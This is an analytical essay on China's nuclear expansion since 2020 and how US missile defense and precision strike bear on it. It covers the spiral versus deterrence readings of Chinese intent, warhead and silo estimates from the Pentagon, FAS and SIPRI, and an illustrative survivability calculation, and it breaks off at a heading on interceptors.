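# China's nuclear buildup, US missile defense and the reading of Chinese AI intentions

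## What do the spiral and ambition readings of a rival claim?

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for the next half century kept an arsenal a fraction of the size of the American and Soviet ones. Since about 2020 it has expanded its nuclear forces faster than any other state, and in 2021 satellite photographs showed large fields of new missile silos under construction in its northern and western deserts. Specialists disagree about why China's leaders want the buildup. One reading is that they are acting out of fear, because US missile defenses and precise conventional weapons had begun to put China's few missiles at risk. Another is that they are acting out of ambition, because a richer China wants the standing, or the freedom to use force, that a larger arsenal may bring. Some specialists think they have both motives.

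The two readings call for opposite policies. The political scientist Charles Glaser compares them in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024). The standard advice for dealing with an expansionist rival is to strengthen US military advantages, communicate resolve and weaken the rival economically and politically. If the rival is merely afraid, these steps can backfire by giving it more to fear. An American official who misreads China's missile silos in either direction may therefore help cause the danger the policy was meant to prevent.

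People who study the US-China AI rivalry have reason to look at this case. They also ask whether Beijing is acting in response to American moves or for its own aims, but they have a much shorter record to work from. The nuclear record covers six decades of weapons, doctrine and official statements. The comparison is an argument by analogy, though, and few specialists on the silos make it themselves.

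### The nuclear vocabulary

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. When two rivals both have this capability and neither can take away the other's, each will suffer unacceptable damage in a nuclear war no matter who strikes first. Cold War strategists called this mutually assured destruction. Talmadge (2019) explains in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship* that Washington has long resisted acknowledging such a relationship with China and has instead sought damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons before launch or in flight. Attacks on the weapons before launch, and on the command systems that control them, are called counterforce and can use nuclear or conventional arms. Missile defense, which consists of sensors and interceptors, is meant to destroy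 the remaining missiles or warheads in flight.

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war, whereas deterrence means threatening the enemy with harm. A state can find damage limitation useful without wanting a nuclear war. In a crisis, both sides run some risk that the fighting will turn nuclear, and the side that expects to suffer less can hold out longer before backing down. Talmadge thinks the United States is probably seeking this advantage because China may not start such a contest if it knows it is at a disadvantage. Chinese planners would understandably dislike this even if they believed that no American president would ever strike first.

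Mao Zedong held that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack and stopping other states from using nuclear threats against China. China has therefore pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no first use. It also adopted a posture that outsiders often call minimum deterrence, in which a state keeps just enough weapons that some would survive an attack and reach the attacker's cities. In 1985 China may have had about 150 warheads, roughly half as many as Britain or France. It stored most of them apart from the missiles and did not build the early-warning network needed for launch on warning, which means retaliating after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands.

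### Two models of rivalry

The American political scientist Robert Jervis established the usual terms of the dispute over rivals' motives in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, which contrasts two accounts of how states come to fight. A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarizes them as opposite mistakes.

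In the spiral model, rivalry grows because states that mainly want security mistake each other's defensive steps for aggression. One state threatens or punishes another and expects better behavior. The other, angered or frightened, expands its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state concludes it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The remedy, in this model, is conciliation.

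In the deterrence model, a neighbor makes a concession to a state with expansive aims, hoping to satisfy it. The expansionist state believes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes further demands. When the neighbor finally decides to stand firm, the expansionist state does not believe the warning and goes too far. The remedy in this model is to stand firm from the start.

The name "deterrence model" is misleading, because someone could reject all of the model's assumptions and still want the United States to keep a powerful retaliatory force. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists five assumptions: that the adversary is highly expansionist, that the two sides have few interests in common, that the adversary knows the defender wants only to keep what it has, that concessions look like weakness, and that backing down on one issue damages credibility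 on all the others.

If the rival knows that our arms are harmless to it, as the third assumption holds, then its objections to them are evidence of bad intent. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, found a clear case of this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that a nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Talmadge reports that American officials have similarly argued that China has nothing to fear from missile defense unless China is aggressive. The opposite error is just as possible. Jervis thought that the British took Hitler for a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

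### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. No higher authority enforces states' promises to each other, so each has to consider what happens if the others cheat.

Jervis borrowed an illustration from Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, the outcome they all prefer. But a hunter can leave to catch a rabbit, and whoever waits while another leaves goes hungry. Jervis only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose there are two hunters, and each values a shared stag at 3, a rabbit caught while the other waits at 2, a rabbit caught when both leave at 1, and waiting alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter stays, then staying is worth 3*p* and leaving is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so staying is better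 only if *p* is above one half. If waiting alone instead means starvation, valued at −9, a hunter who still values the stag at 3 will stay only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

A state that holds back alone is left disarmed while its rival arms. The worse that outcome would be, the more trust the state needs before it will hold back, even if it wants nothing that belongs to anyone else. A government that thinks one surprise attack could wipe out its nuclear force therefore needs a great deal of trust.

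Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. If defense does, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival's next response will be smaller still, and the arms race gradually ends. If offense does, states have an incentive to arm early and strike first. The second condition is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, states that want only safety can recognize each other, and a would-be aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys.

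In Jervis's account, the worst combination is when offense has the advantage and offensive arms can't be told apart from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 came close to this, because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so even satisfied powers behaved like aggressors. Jervis thought most of history has been milder, with defense having the advantage but the two kinds of arms still hard to tell apart. If the arms can be told apart but offense has the advantage, there may be no security dilemma, but aggression is still possible and states have to watch each other closely. He called the situation doubly stable only when defense has the advantage and the arms are easy to tell apart.

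Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offense and defense. Neither superpower could protect its cities from the other, and each refrained from attack because its own population was, in effect, a hostage. A state that could protect its people would be free to change the status quo. Jervis therefore counted city defenses as offensive, along with highly accurate warheads. He counted submarine-launched missiles as defensive because those of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and would not be used to hunt the other side's submarines.

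Silo-based intercontinental missiles can be used to destroy cities in retaliation or to attack the enemy's missiles at the start of a war. Because governments like a wide margin of insurance, either purpose can explain a very large number of them. Writing about the Soviet Union, Jervis observed that "It is very difficult to infer the other's intentions from its military posture." The same is largely true of China, so counting the silos in its deserts cannot settle the argument about its motives.

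### States that are both afraid and greedy

So far, the rival has been either frightened or expansionist. Glaser objected in 1992 that this leaves out the state that is both. In Glaser's terms, a security seeker wants to keep what it has and arms only because it fears others, while a greedy state wants to change the status quo even when it is secure. "Greedy" is a technical term, which Glaser chose because "expansionist" blurs the difference between a state that expands out of fear and one that would expand anyway. Greed and insecurity are separate traits that vary by degree, and combining them gives four kinds of rival.

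| | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | Little to compete over; avoid giving it reasons for fear | Deter it and compete: build military advantages, show resolve |
| **Insecure** | Favor defensive forces, unilateral restraint and arms control | Keep a strong deterrent while threatening its security as little as possible; every option carries serious risk |

The advice in three of the table's cells comes from the Foreign Affairs essay. The essay recommends no policy for the secure security seeker, so that entry is an inference from the rest of the theory.

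The bottom-right cell, a rival that is both greedy and insecure, is the hard case. Restraint may tempt such a rival, but a deterrent strong enough to discourage it may also frighten it, which would make it harder to deter. Glaser offers Russia before the invasion of Ukraine as a likely example. If Russia was both greedy and insecure, giving up NATO expansion might only have delayed the war, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead held out the prospect of membership without granting it, which may have alarmed Moscow without deterring it. Glaser thinks China is probably both greedy and insecure too.

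Taiwan makes the sorting even harder. In most respects the United States and China should feel safe from each other, because an ocean separates them and both have nuclear forces. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so Chinese officials describe the possible use of force there as a matter of security. Even defensive weapons on the island look threatening to them because they reduce China's ability to coerce it. Glaser concludes that this is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the status quo, which a security dilemma then makes worse. Two analysts who agree on every fact about China's forces could still put China in different columns of the table, depending on whose account of Taiwan they accept. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that if a state sincerely believes its illegitimate claims are legitimate, concessions may be safer than usual and standing firm more dangerous.

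Evidence of aggressive plans does not refute the spiral reading. Historians have argued that Germany wanted expansion in 1914 and deliberately provoked the war. Glaser replies that their argument is compatible with the spiral model's central claims. To discredit the model, critics would have to show that something other than insecurity made Germany want war.

### Signals that a greedy state would not send

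If the two types can buy the same missiles, those purchases can't tell them apart. Professions of peace can't either, since a greedy state can make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, instead examines costly signals, which are actions that involve real sacrifice or risk. In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

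A concession shows that a state is a security seeker only if it is too large for a greedy state to make but small enough that a security seeker still would. A security seeker gains a lot from being trusted because it gets the cooperation it wanted. A greedy state gains mainly the chance to exploit the other side, and it loses that benefit if the concession gives up the means of doing so. If the concession is too small, both types will make it and others can't tell them apart.

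Talmadge points out that the Soviet Union also made a no-first-use pledge late in the Cold War, so China's pledge alone might not mean much. China's older posture, a small force with most of its warheads in storage, was better evidence of its intentions because it made disarming an opponent by surprise virtually impossible. By Kydd's logic, a state planning a nuclear first strike could not have accepted that limit. A state that hoped to seize an island by conventional means might have, so the posture was evidence against plans for a first strike but little evidence about conventional ambitions.

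Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, though people playing for small stakes may not behave like governments with nuclear weapons. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about real states. When defense has a clear advantage, greedy states also adopt defensive arms, so the choice reveals little and only a large concession would be convincing. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only where offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Silo-based missiles do not meet the first condition, since they cannot be clearly classed as offensive or defensive.

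### Three meanings of ambition

The ambition reading can also mean any of at least three claims about China: that it seeks status, that it wants freedom to coerce, or that it aims for parity or superiority. Each predicts something different, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A state that seeks status wants the rank that it thinks a great power's arsenal confers. It cares how others regard it, so it has a reason to build forces that are visible and comparable to those of its peers, whether or not they would survive an attack. Glaser lists great-power status among the aims of greedy states, but the Foreign Affairs essay also describes work by William Wohlforth, who applied the logic of the security dilemma to status. A government unsure whether its peers recognize its standing can start an unnecessary competition, so status-seeking can't be classed simply as a greedy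 motive.

Freedom to coerce is a more dangerous aim. A state with this aim uses its arsenal as a nuclear shield, to keep outsiders from intervening while it fights a conventional war. Jervis noted in 1978 that making a rival less vulnerable can help cooperation but may also give it a shield for hostile actions. A shield and a purely retaliatory force can consist of the same weapons, because both require missiles that would survive a first strike and get through defenses. Evidence that China wants a shield would therefore have to come largely from its plans for conventional war and its conduct in crises.

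Parity means rough equality with the United States and Russia in nuclear forces, and superiority means an advantage over them. A state with either aim values relative numbers for their own sake. Jervis described two arguments for caring about these numbers even when a state's second strike is safe. Third parties may read a shortfall as a lack of power or will, and a state with more weapons might wear down its opponent's missiles in a slow series of limited strikes while its remaining force deterred retaliation against its cities. He was skeptical of both arguments because they depend on what leaders believe, and a side can remove much of superiority's bargaining value by convincingly denying that it matters. If China's leaders nevertheless believed that numbers mattered, as they may, they would have reason to keep building well after their ability to retaliate was secure. If they wanted superiority,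 they would also have reason to invest in the accurate warheads and missile defenses that a purely retaliatory force can do without.

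## What has China built since 2020, and how well is it known?

China publishes no figures for its nuclear forces. Satellites photograph its silos and submarine bases, and the army displays new missiles at parades, but outsiders cannot see the warheads. Analysts estimate how many there are from the number of launchers and the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium they think China has made. Projections for 2030 are even less certain because they also depend on decisions China's leaders may not have made yet.

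### Who counts the warheads

Two groups produce most of the numbers in the debate. One is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which must report to Congress every year on China's military and can draw on secret intelligence. The other is a small team around Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an American research group. The team publishes the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kristensen and Korda also write the chapter on nuclear forces in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so agreement between SIPRI and the Notebook is not independent confirmation.

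For each type of missile, the team judges how many launchers have a nuclear role and how many warheads each launcher probably has. The latest SIPRI chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), also relies on Pentagon assessments at several points, so even the two groups are only partly independent. The method is still better than the alternatives. In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, and Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, replied that this was wrong by an order of magnitude.

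The Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) started from different baselines. In its 2020 report, the Pentagon published its first figure for China's stockpile, in the "low 200s", based on data from late 2019. FAS estimated 290 for the same date. *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (FAS, 2020) attributed the gap mainly to the word "operational" in the Pentagon's text. FAS had also counted warheads it assumed China had already made for new mobile missiles and for two submarines not yet in service, as well as some bombs for aircraft with no active nuclear mission. Without those, its estimate would have been about 215.

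China's arsenal has doubled or tripled, depending on the baseline. The current independent estimate of 620 warheads is a little more than twice the earlier figure of 290. This is the fairer comparison because both figures include warheads for launchers that are not yet in service. The Pentagon's estimates have tripled, from the low 200s to the low 600s.

The latest edition of the Pentagon report, released on December 23, 2025, put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and described production as slower than in previous years, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. A later Pentagon statement, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), put the stockpile above 600 and repeated the projection for 2030. The July 2026 Notebook, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of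 620, which its summary rounds to 600. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon's count is too low.

| Warheads | Date they refer to | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low 200s | Late 2019 | Estimate, "operational" warheads | Pentagon report of 2020 |
| About 290 | Late 2019 | Estimate, all warheads thought to exist | Federation of American Scientists |
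| Low 600s | Through 2024 | Estimate | Pentagon report of December 2025, in Korda |
| About 600 | January 2025 | Estimate | SIPRI, in Kristensen and Korda |
| About 620 | January 2026 | Estimate | SIPRI, in Kristensen and Korda |
| About 600 to 620 | July 2026 | Estimate | Nuclear Notebook, Kristensen and colleagues |
| More than 1,000 | By 2030 | Projection | Pentagon report of December 2025, in Korda |

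### The silo fields

The silos are the best-documented part of the buildup. In 2021 several private research teams, including FAS, used commercial satellite images to find three silo fields under construction. The field near Hami has about 120 silos, the one near Yumen about 110 and the one near Ordos about 90, for a total of about 320. Before 2020 China had only about twenty silos for intercontinental missiles, all for the DF-5, an old liquid-fueled missile. The new fields are for solid-fueled missiles, which crews can launch much faster. China is also more than doubling the number of DF-5 silos, and the Pentagon expects it to end up with about 50.

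The number of silos that hold missiles is harder to establish. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320. Korda's team, which watches the fields in commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to confirm this, though Korda notes that the Pentagon may be using intercepted communications or human sources. Defence Industry Europe, in *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026), reported that SIPRI put the number of loaded missiles in the hundreds, but the SIPRI chapter itself only cites the Pentagon's "more than 100", which remains the better-supported figure. China might also leave some silos empty on purpose, since an attacker would still have to aim at all of them and China would save the cost of the missiles.

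Outsiders think the silo fields hold DF-31B missiles, partly because the army displayed a truck carrying a canister marked DF-31BJ at the September 2025 parade in Beijing. Korda thinks the J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the army also uses for silos. China fired a DF-31B from Hainan Island into the Pacific in September 2024, in its first such test since 1980. Analysts think each DF-31B in the silo fields carries one warhead, although China has known how to put several on one missile since the 1980s.

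The quality of the work is also in some doubt. The Pentagon linked corruption in Chinese defense procurement to malfunctioning silo lids. It did not report how many silos were affected or whether China has since repaired them.

### Mobile missiles, submarines and bombers

China also has more than 100 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, which are harder to find than silos. Most carry single-warhead versions of the DF-31. The newer DF-41, in service since 2020, can probably carry up to three warheads. The 2025 parade included another mobile missile, the DF-61. Its launcher looks much like the DF-41's, but outsiders know little else about it.

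The DF-26 is the hardest missile to count because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its range is about 4,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Guam. The Pentagon counted between 16 and 30 launchers in 2018, 80 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, and its figure is now about 300. In 2020 FAS guessed that fewer than 50 had a nuclear role. The estimate of 620 warheads includes 100 for the DF-26, based on an assumption that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. If the share were half, the total would rise by 50, more than twice the growth that SIPRI recorded for the whole arsenal in 2025. The Pentagon also thinks the DF-26 would suit a low-yield warhead of less than 10 kilotons, but specialists disagree about why China would want one.

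China has six submarines that carry 12 ballistic missiles each, for a total of 72 warheads if each missile carries one. These submarines first carried the JL-2, which cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. US officials disclosed in 2022 that China had begun to replace it with the JL-3. *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the JL-3's range at about 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach parts of the continental United States from China's coastal waters. A quieter class of submarine appears to be behind schedule.

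On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile that landed in the Pacific more than 7,200 kilometers away. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 and that China had never tested that missile at its full range. A JL-2 would be an odd choice, because the Pentagon thinks JL-3s have already replaced all the deployed JL-2s. If both judgments are right, the launch is good evidence that a Chinese crew can fire a long-range missile from a submarine, but it provides little evidence about the JL-3.

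China's nuclear bomber force is small. China tested nuclear bombs from aircraft in the 1960s and 1970s, then let the mission lapse. The Pentagon reported in 2018 that the air force had taken it up again. A modified bomber, the H-6N, entered service in 2020, and in 2025 China first displayed the JL-1, the ballistic missile it is meant to launch in flight. Analysts estimate that these aircraft have about 20 warheads. A stealth bomber may follow in the 2030s.

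In July 2021 China also tested a weapon that does not fit any of these categories. An ordinary ballistic missile follows a high arc that a defender can calculate early in its flight. In this test, a rocket put a glider into a partial orbit, and the glider came down before completing a full circle of the Earth. Once in the atmosphere, such a glider can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. CSIS points out that the unpredictable timing and path could help a warhead get past missile defenses. Neither the Pentagon's latest totals nor SIPRI's include a deployed weapon of this kind.

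### Warning and readiness

When China kept its warheads in storage, an attack could have landed before its crews had any weapon ready to fire. China now seems to be preparing to launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon believes China has at least three satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. It thinks they can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the attack. The United States and Russia use the same two-step check, which guards against a false alarm from a single type of sensor.

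In 2020 FAS called the Pentagon's evidence for launch on warning circumstantial, since China had kept missiles in silos for decades without adopting such a policy. The evidence has since become stronger. Missile units now practice keeping part of the force at high readiness and firing before an enemy's missiles arrive, and in December 2024 they launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is likely adopting launch on warning, but that outsiders do not know who would have the authority to launch or how much verification a launch would require.

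Most of the warheads are probably still in storage. SIPRI estimates that China may have had up to 34 deployed with its forces in January 2026, but Kristensen and Korda call that number very uncertain. The estimate depends partly on private remarks by US officials that submarines on patrol may be carrying nuclear weapons.

### The projection for 2030

China would have to add about 75 to 95 warheads a year to grow from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by 2030, depending on whether the deadline is the end of 2030 or the beginning. SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025. China has matched the faster pace before, by the Pentagon's count, which rose from over 400 in its 2022 report to over 500 in the next. Korda calls the projection of 1,000 warheads "increasingly plausible".

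One warhead for every silo would not be enough to reach that number. The estimate of 620 already includes about 150 warheads for the three fields, so the total would rise to roughly 790. The rest would have to come from missiles with several warheads, more DF-26s with a nuclear role, or new submarines and aircraft.

China might also run short of material for warheads. CSIS cites a 2021 estimate that China had 2.9 tons of weapons plutonium and 14 tons of highly enriched uranium, and concludes that an arsenal of more than 1,000 warheads would require new production. Two reactors under construction at Xiapu, which Chinese officials describe as civilian power plants, could supply plutonium. The Pentagon thought in 2025 that the first was still in testing, but Korda reports that newer satellite images suggest it may be running. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language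 sources, finds that the shortage limits China less than outsiders often assume.

The Pentagon's forecasting record is mixed. In 2020 it expected China's stockpile to double within a decade, to fewer than 500 warheads, but by 2023 it reported more than 500. In 2022 it projected about 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure that Korda has not found in any later edition of the Pentagon's report. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Pentagon seems to have extrapolated this figure from growth between 2019 and 2021. If so, the projection should not count as evidence that Beijing has set itself a target.

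### China beside the United States and Russia

China's force is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 the United States had 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia had 4,400, about six and seven times as many as China. The gap in deployed warheads is far wider, with nearly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia and possibly 34 for China. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have little more than a quarter of the present American stockpile.

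By SIPRI's count, however, China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Many of these are silos that may be empty, and most of the others hold missiles with a single warhead. Officials can present China as a near-equal by citing launchers or play down the buildup by citing warheads.

### What Beijing says

When the first pictures of the silos appeared in 2021, Chinese media dismissed the structures as windmills. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, denied that China was dramatically expanding its arsenal, but said it would keep modernizing its weapons for reliability and safety.

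The fullest recent statement of China's nuclear policy is a government white paper on arms control from November 27, 2025. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the white paper commits China to keeping its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and to its policy of no first use. The white paper also denies that China has ever joined a nuclear arms race or ever will. The 2015 and 2019 white papers used the same phrase about a minimum level. Beijing has never said how many warheads that means, so the phrase would be as consistent with an arsenal of 1,000 as it was with one of 290.

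Chinese military writing has changed more than the official papers. Cheng cites the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, which compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook. The 2020 edition omits earlier references to limits on China's nuclear forces. The omission may mean the leadership had lifted those limits, though Cheng cautions that such texts do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

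## How could US missile defense and precision weapons threaten China's ability to retaliate?

China's ability to deter the United States depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many could still reach the United States after an American attack. Chinese planners worry about an attack in two stages. The United States would first use nuclear weapons, and perhaps precise conventional ones, to destroy most of China's missiles on the ground. American interceptors would then try to stop the few warheads China could still fire back. Talmadge describes this second stage as mopping up a "ragged retaliation", meaning a weak and disorganized reply from a force that has just been hit.

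Li and Wu (2024), both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* that American interceptors would face only the Chinese warheads that survived a first strike, and that number could be very small. American officials usually answer that their homeland defenses are far too small to stop a large Chinese attack. Li and Wu count 44 to 64 interceptors in the American system. If the defenders fire four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can engage only 16 warheads, and China has hundreds. Chinese experts agree that the system could not stop a large attack, but they don't think this answers the concern about a first strike.

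Chinese experts made this argument long before the buildup. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), an American science advocacy group, summarized an earlier article in which Li Bin and Nie Hongyi said that interceptors, combined with a massive first strike, could make Chinese leaders doubt they could retaliate.

### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows why a small defense can matter. Suppose China has *W* warheads that can reach the United States, and a fraction *s* of them survives the first strike. The United States has *I* interceptors and fires *n* of them at each target, and each shot has an independent chance *p* of destroying it. The defenders can engage *I*/*n* warheads, so the number they do engage, *E*, is either *I*/*n* or the number of survivors, *sW*, whichever is smaller. A warhead they engage gets through only if all *n* shots miss, which has a probability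 of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number that gets through is:

(*sW* − *E*) + *E*(1 − *p*)^*n*

The table assumes four shots per target, as Li and Wu do, and a 50 percent chance that each shot works. It also assumes that 10 percent of the warheads survive a first strike. The two percentages are made up for illustration.

| Chinese warheads | First strike? | Warheads launched | US interceptors | Warheads engaged | Expected to get through |
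|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 100 | 44 | 11 | About 90 |
| 100 | Yes | 10 | 44 | 10 | About 0.6 |
| 400 | Yes | 40 | 44 | 11 | About 30 |
| 400 | Yes | 40 | 400 | 40 | About 2.5 |
| 1,240 | Yes | 124 | 400 | 100 | About 30 |

The 44 US interceptors hardly matter against China's full force of 100 warheads. After a US first strike, however, they can engage every surviving warhead, and on average fewer than one gets through. If China starts with 400 warheads, enough survive the strike to overwhelm the 44 interceptors, and about 30 get through. If the United States then builds 400 interceptors, the expected number getting through falls to 2.5, and China needs about 1,240 warheads to bring it back to 30. That total is close to the Pentagon's projection for 2030, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

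An average of 0.6 warheads getting through would not make an attack safe. If ten warheads survive and each has a one in sixteen chance of getting through, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one does. An American president would face nearly even odds of losing a city, but a Chinese leader might still not want to rely on those odds for deterrence.

In this example, if China responds to interceptors only by building warheads, it has to add more warheads than the United States adds interceptors. Once the defenders have more targets than they can engage, each extra interceptor stops about 0.23 warheads. Because only one Chinese warhead in ten survives, China has to build about 2.3 more to offset each one. It could get the same result by protecting the warheads it already has. With 400 warheads and 400 American interceptors, raising the survival rate from 10 to 31 percent would also let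 about 30 through.

The calculation leaves out several things that would help China, including decoys. If each of the 40 surviving warheads in the fourth row traveled with four decoys that the defenders could not tell from warheads, the defenders would have 200 objects to shoot at and only two interceptors for each. About ten warheads would get through instead of 2.5.

Another is correlated failure. The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, but interceptors of the same design may share a fault, or a radar may send all four interceptors toward the wrong object. If the four shots always succeeded or failed together, about 20 of the 40 warheads would get through.

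Launch on warning would make the largest difference. If China fired half of its 400 warheads before the first strike landed, and a tenth of the rest survived, it could launch 220 in total, and about 126 would get through. This may be one reason China has been building warning satellites and radars, although launching on warning also carries the risk of responding to a false alarm.

Some of the omitted factors would weaken China's ability to retaliate. Some of its missiles would fail in flight, and an attack on its command system might keep launch orders from reaching surviving crews.

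### How much of the force would survive?

The survival rate is the hardest of these numbers to know. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine China's chances of retaliating. In such a model, the analyst lists each side's weapons, assigns a probability that the attacker destroys each target, and calculates what is left to retaliate with. Wu modeled a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010.

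China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three years. It was especially weak in 2000, before China had its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles. By 2010 it had some, but Wu still found that it could not count on landing even one warhead. Wu concludes that China's leaders had a very low standard for deterrence, requiring only that an enemy be unsure of escaping retaliation. The model therefore supports the claim that China's force was vulnerable. It also suggests that Chinese leaders had put up with this for decades, so vulnerability alone doesn't explain why they began to build so quickly around 2020.

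The results of such a model depend heavily on its inputs, and the important ones are secret. *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman 2021) replicated and extended Wu's analysis using ranges of values instead of single guesses, so that the answer reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. In the example above, with 400 warheads and 44 interceptors, a survival rate between 5 and 20 percent means that about 10 to 70 warheads get through.

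Wu's last case is 2010, and both countries have since changed China's chances of being able to retaliate. China has added about 320 silos. An attacker knows where they are, but aiming two warheads at each would use 640, more than a third of the nearly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. More targets spread an attack more thinly, so the survival rate is not really fixed, although the example assumes it is. Li and Wu, however, argue that the American arsenal is so much larger that even halving either side's total would not change the outcome much, and that the survival of China's weapons depends more on whether the United States can find them.

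Talmadge lists American improvements in guidance, remote sensing, data processing, communications and artificial intelligence that make Chinese nuclear forces easier to target. Mobile missiles were meant to be harder to target because a missile truck can move after a satellite has photographed it. Clouds and darkness also hide trucks from ordinary satellite cameras. But in the article that the Union of Concerned Scientists summarized, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi warned that American submarines could fire from closer to China, leaving the trucks less time to get away.

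Radar satellites could also threaten China's ability to retaliate by tracking its mobile missile launchers. A ground moving target indicator is a radar that detects moving objects by the change in frequency of the signal they reflect. It works through clouds and at night. Under designs from around 2000, about twenty satellites in low orbit would have covered most of the Earth. Each could have detected a large vehicle up to 2,800 kilometers away and followed it for more than ten minutes before the next satellite took over. The United States started its first program of this kind in 1998. When Li and Wu wrote in 2024, it had still not deployed a system, though it had renewed the effort. Even a working system could not track a parked truck, because a stationary vehicle does not produce the change in frequency.

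Submarines are another way to hide missiles, but China's are noisy. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Type 094, which carries China's submarine-launched missiles, was louder than Soviet missile submarines of the Cold War. Chinese submarines also have to pass through straits between islands that the United States and its allies control to reach the open Pacific. Sensors on the seabed in those straits can detect even very quiet submarines passing overhead.

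Li and Wu point out that hunting submarines and intercepting missiles work together. If the US Navy can locate a Chinese submarine precisely, it can sink the submarine before it fires. If the Navy knows only roughly where the submarine is, it can send ships with interceptors to wait nearby. If it has lost the submarine altogether, the United States would have to depend on its homeland defenses alone. Those defenses face north, so missiles fired from a Chinese submarine in the South Pacific might get around them.

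Conventional weapons add to the problem because a president might be more willing to use them than nuclear ones. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that such American capabilities might strongly pressure China to expand its force or to replace its policy of assured retaliation with a riskier one, such as launch on warning. A conventional attack on China's missiles would also severely strain its no-first-use pledge, because Beijing would have to either accept the loss of its deterrent or use nuclear weapons first.

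The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China was not a party and built many missiles of this kind. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed it to deploy such missiles in Asia. They would mainly threaten bases and launchers near the coast, because China's new silo fields are too far inland for American conventional missiles to reach.

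CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes that China's force is much more open to a disarming strike than the number of its warheads suggests. It cites Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran's mobile launchers. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in the waves that followed, while Israel hunted the launchers. Ukraine has also struck Russian strategic bombers. The comparison with Iran is limited because Israeli aircraft could operate there with little opposition, whereas China has strong air defenses, far more territory, and tunnels that probably protect many of its missiles from conventional attack.

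### Interceptors since 2002

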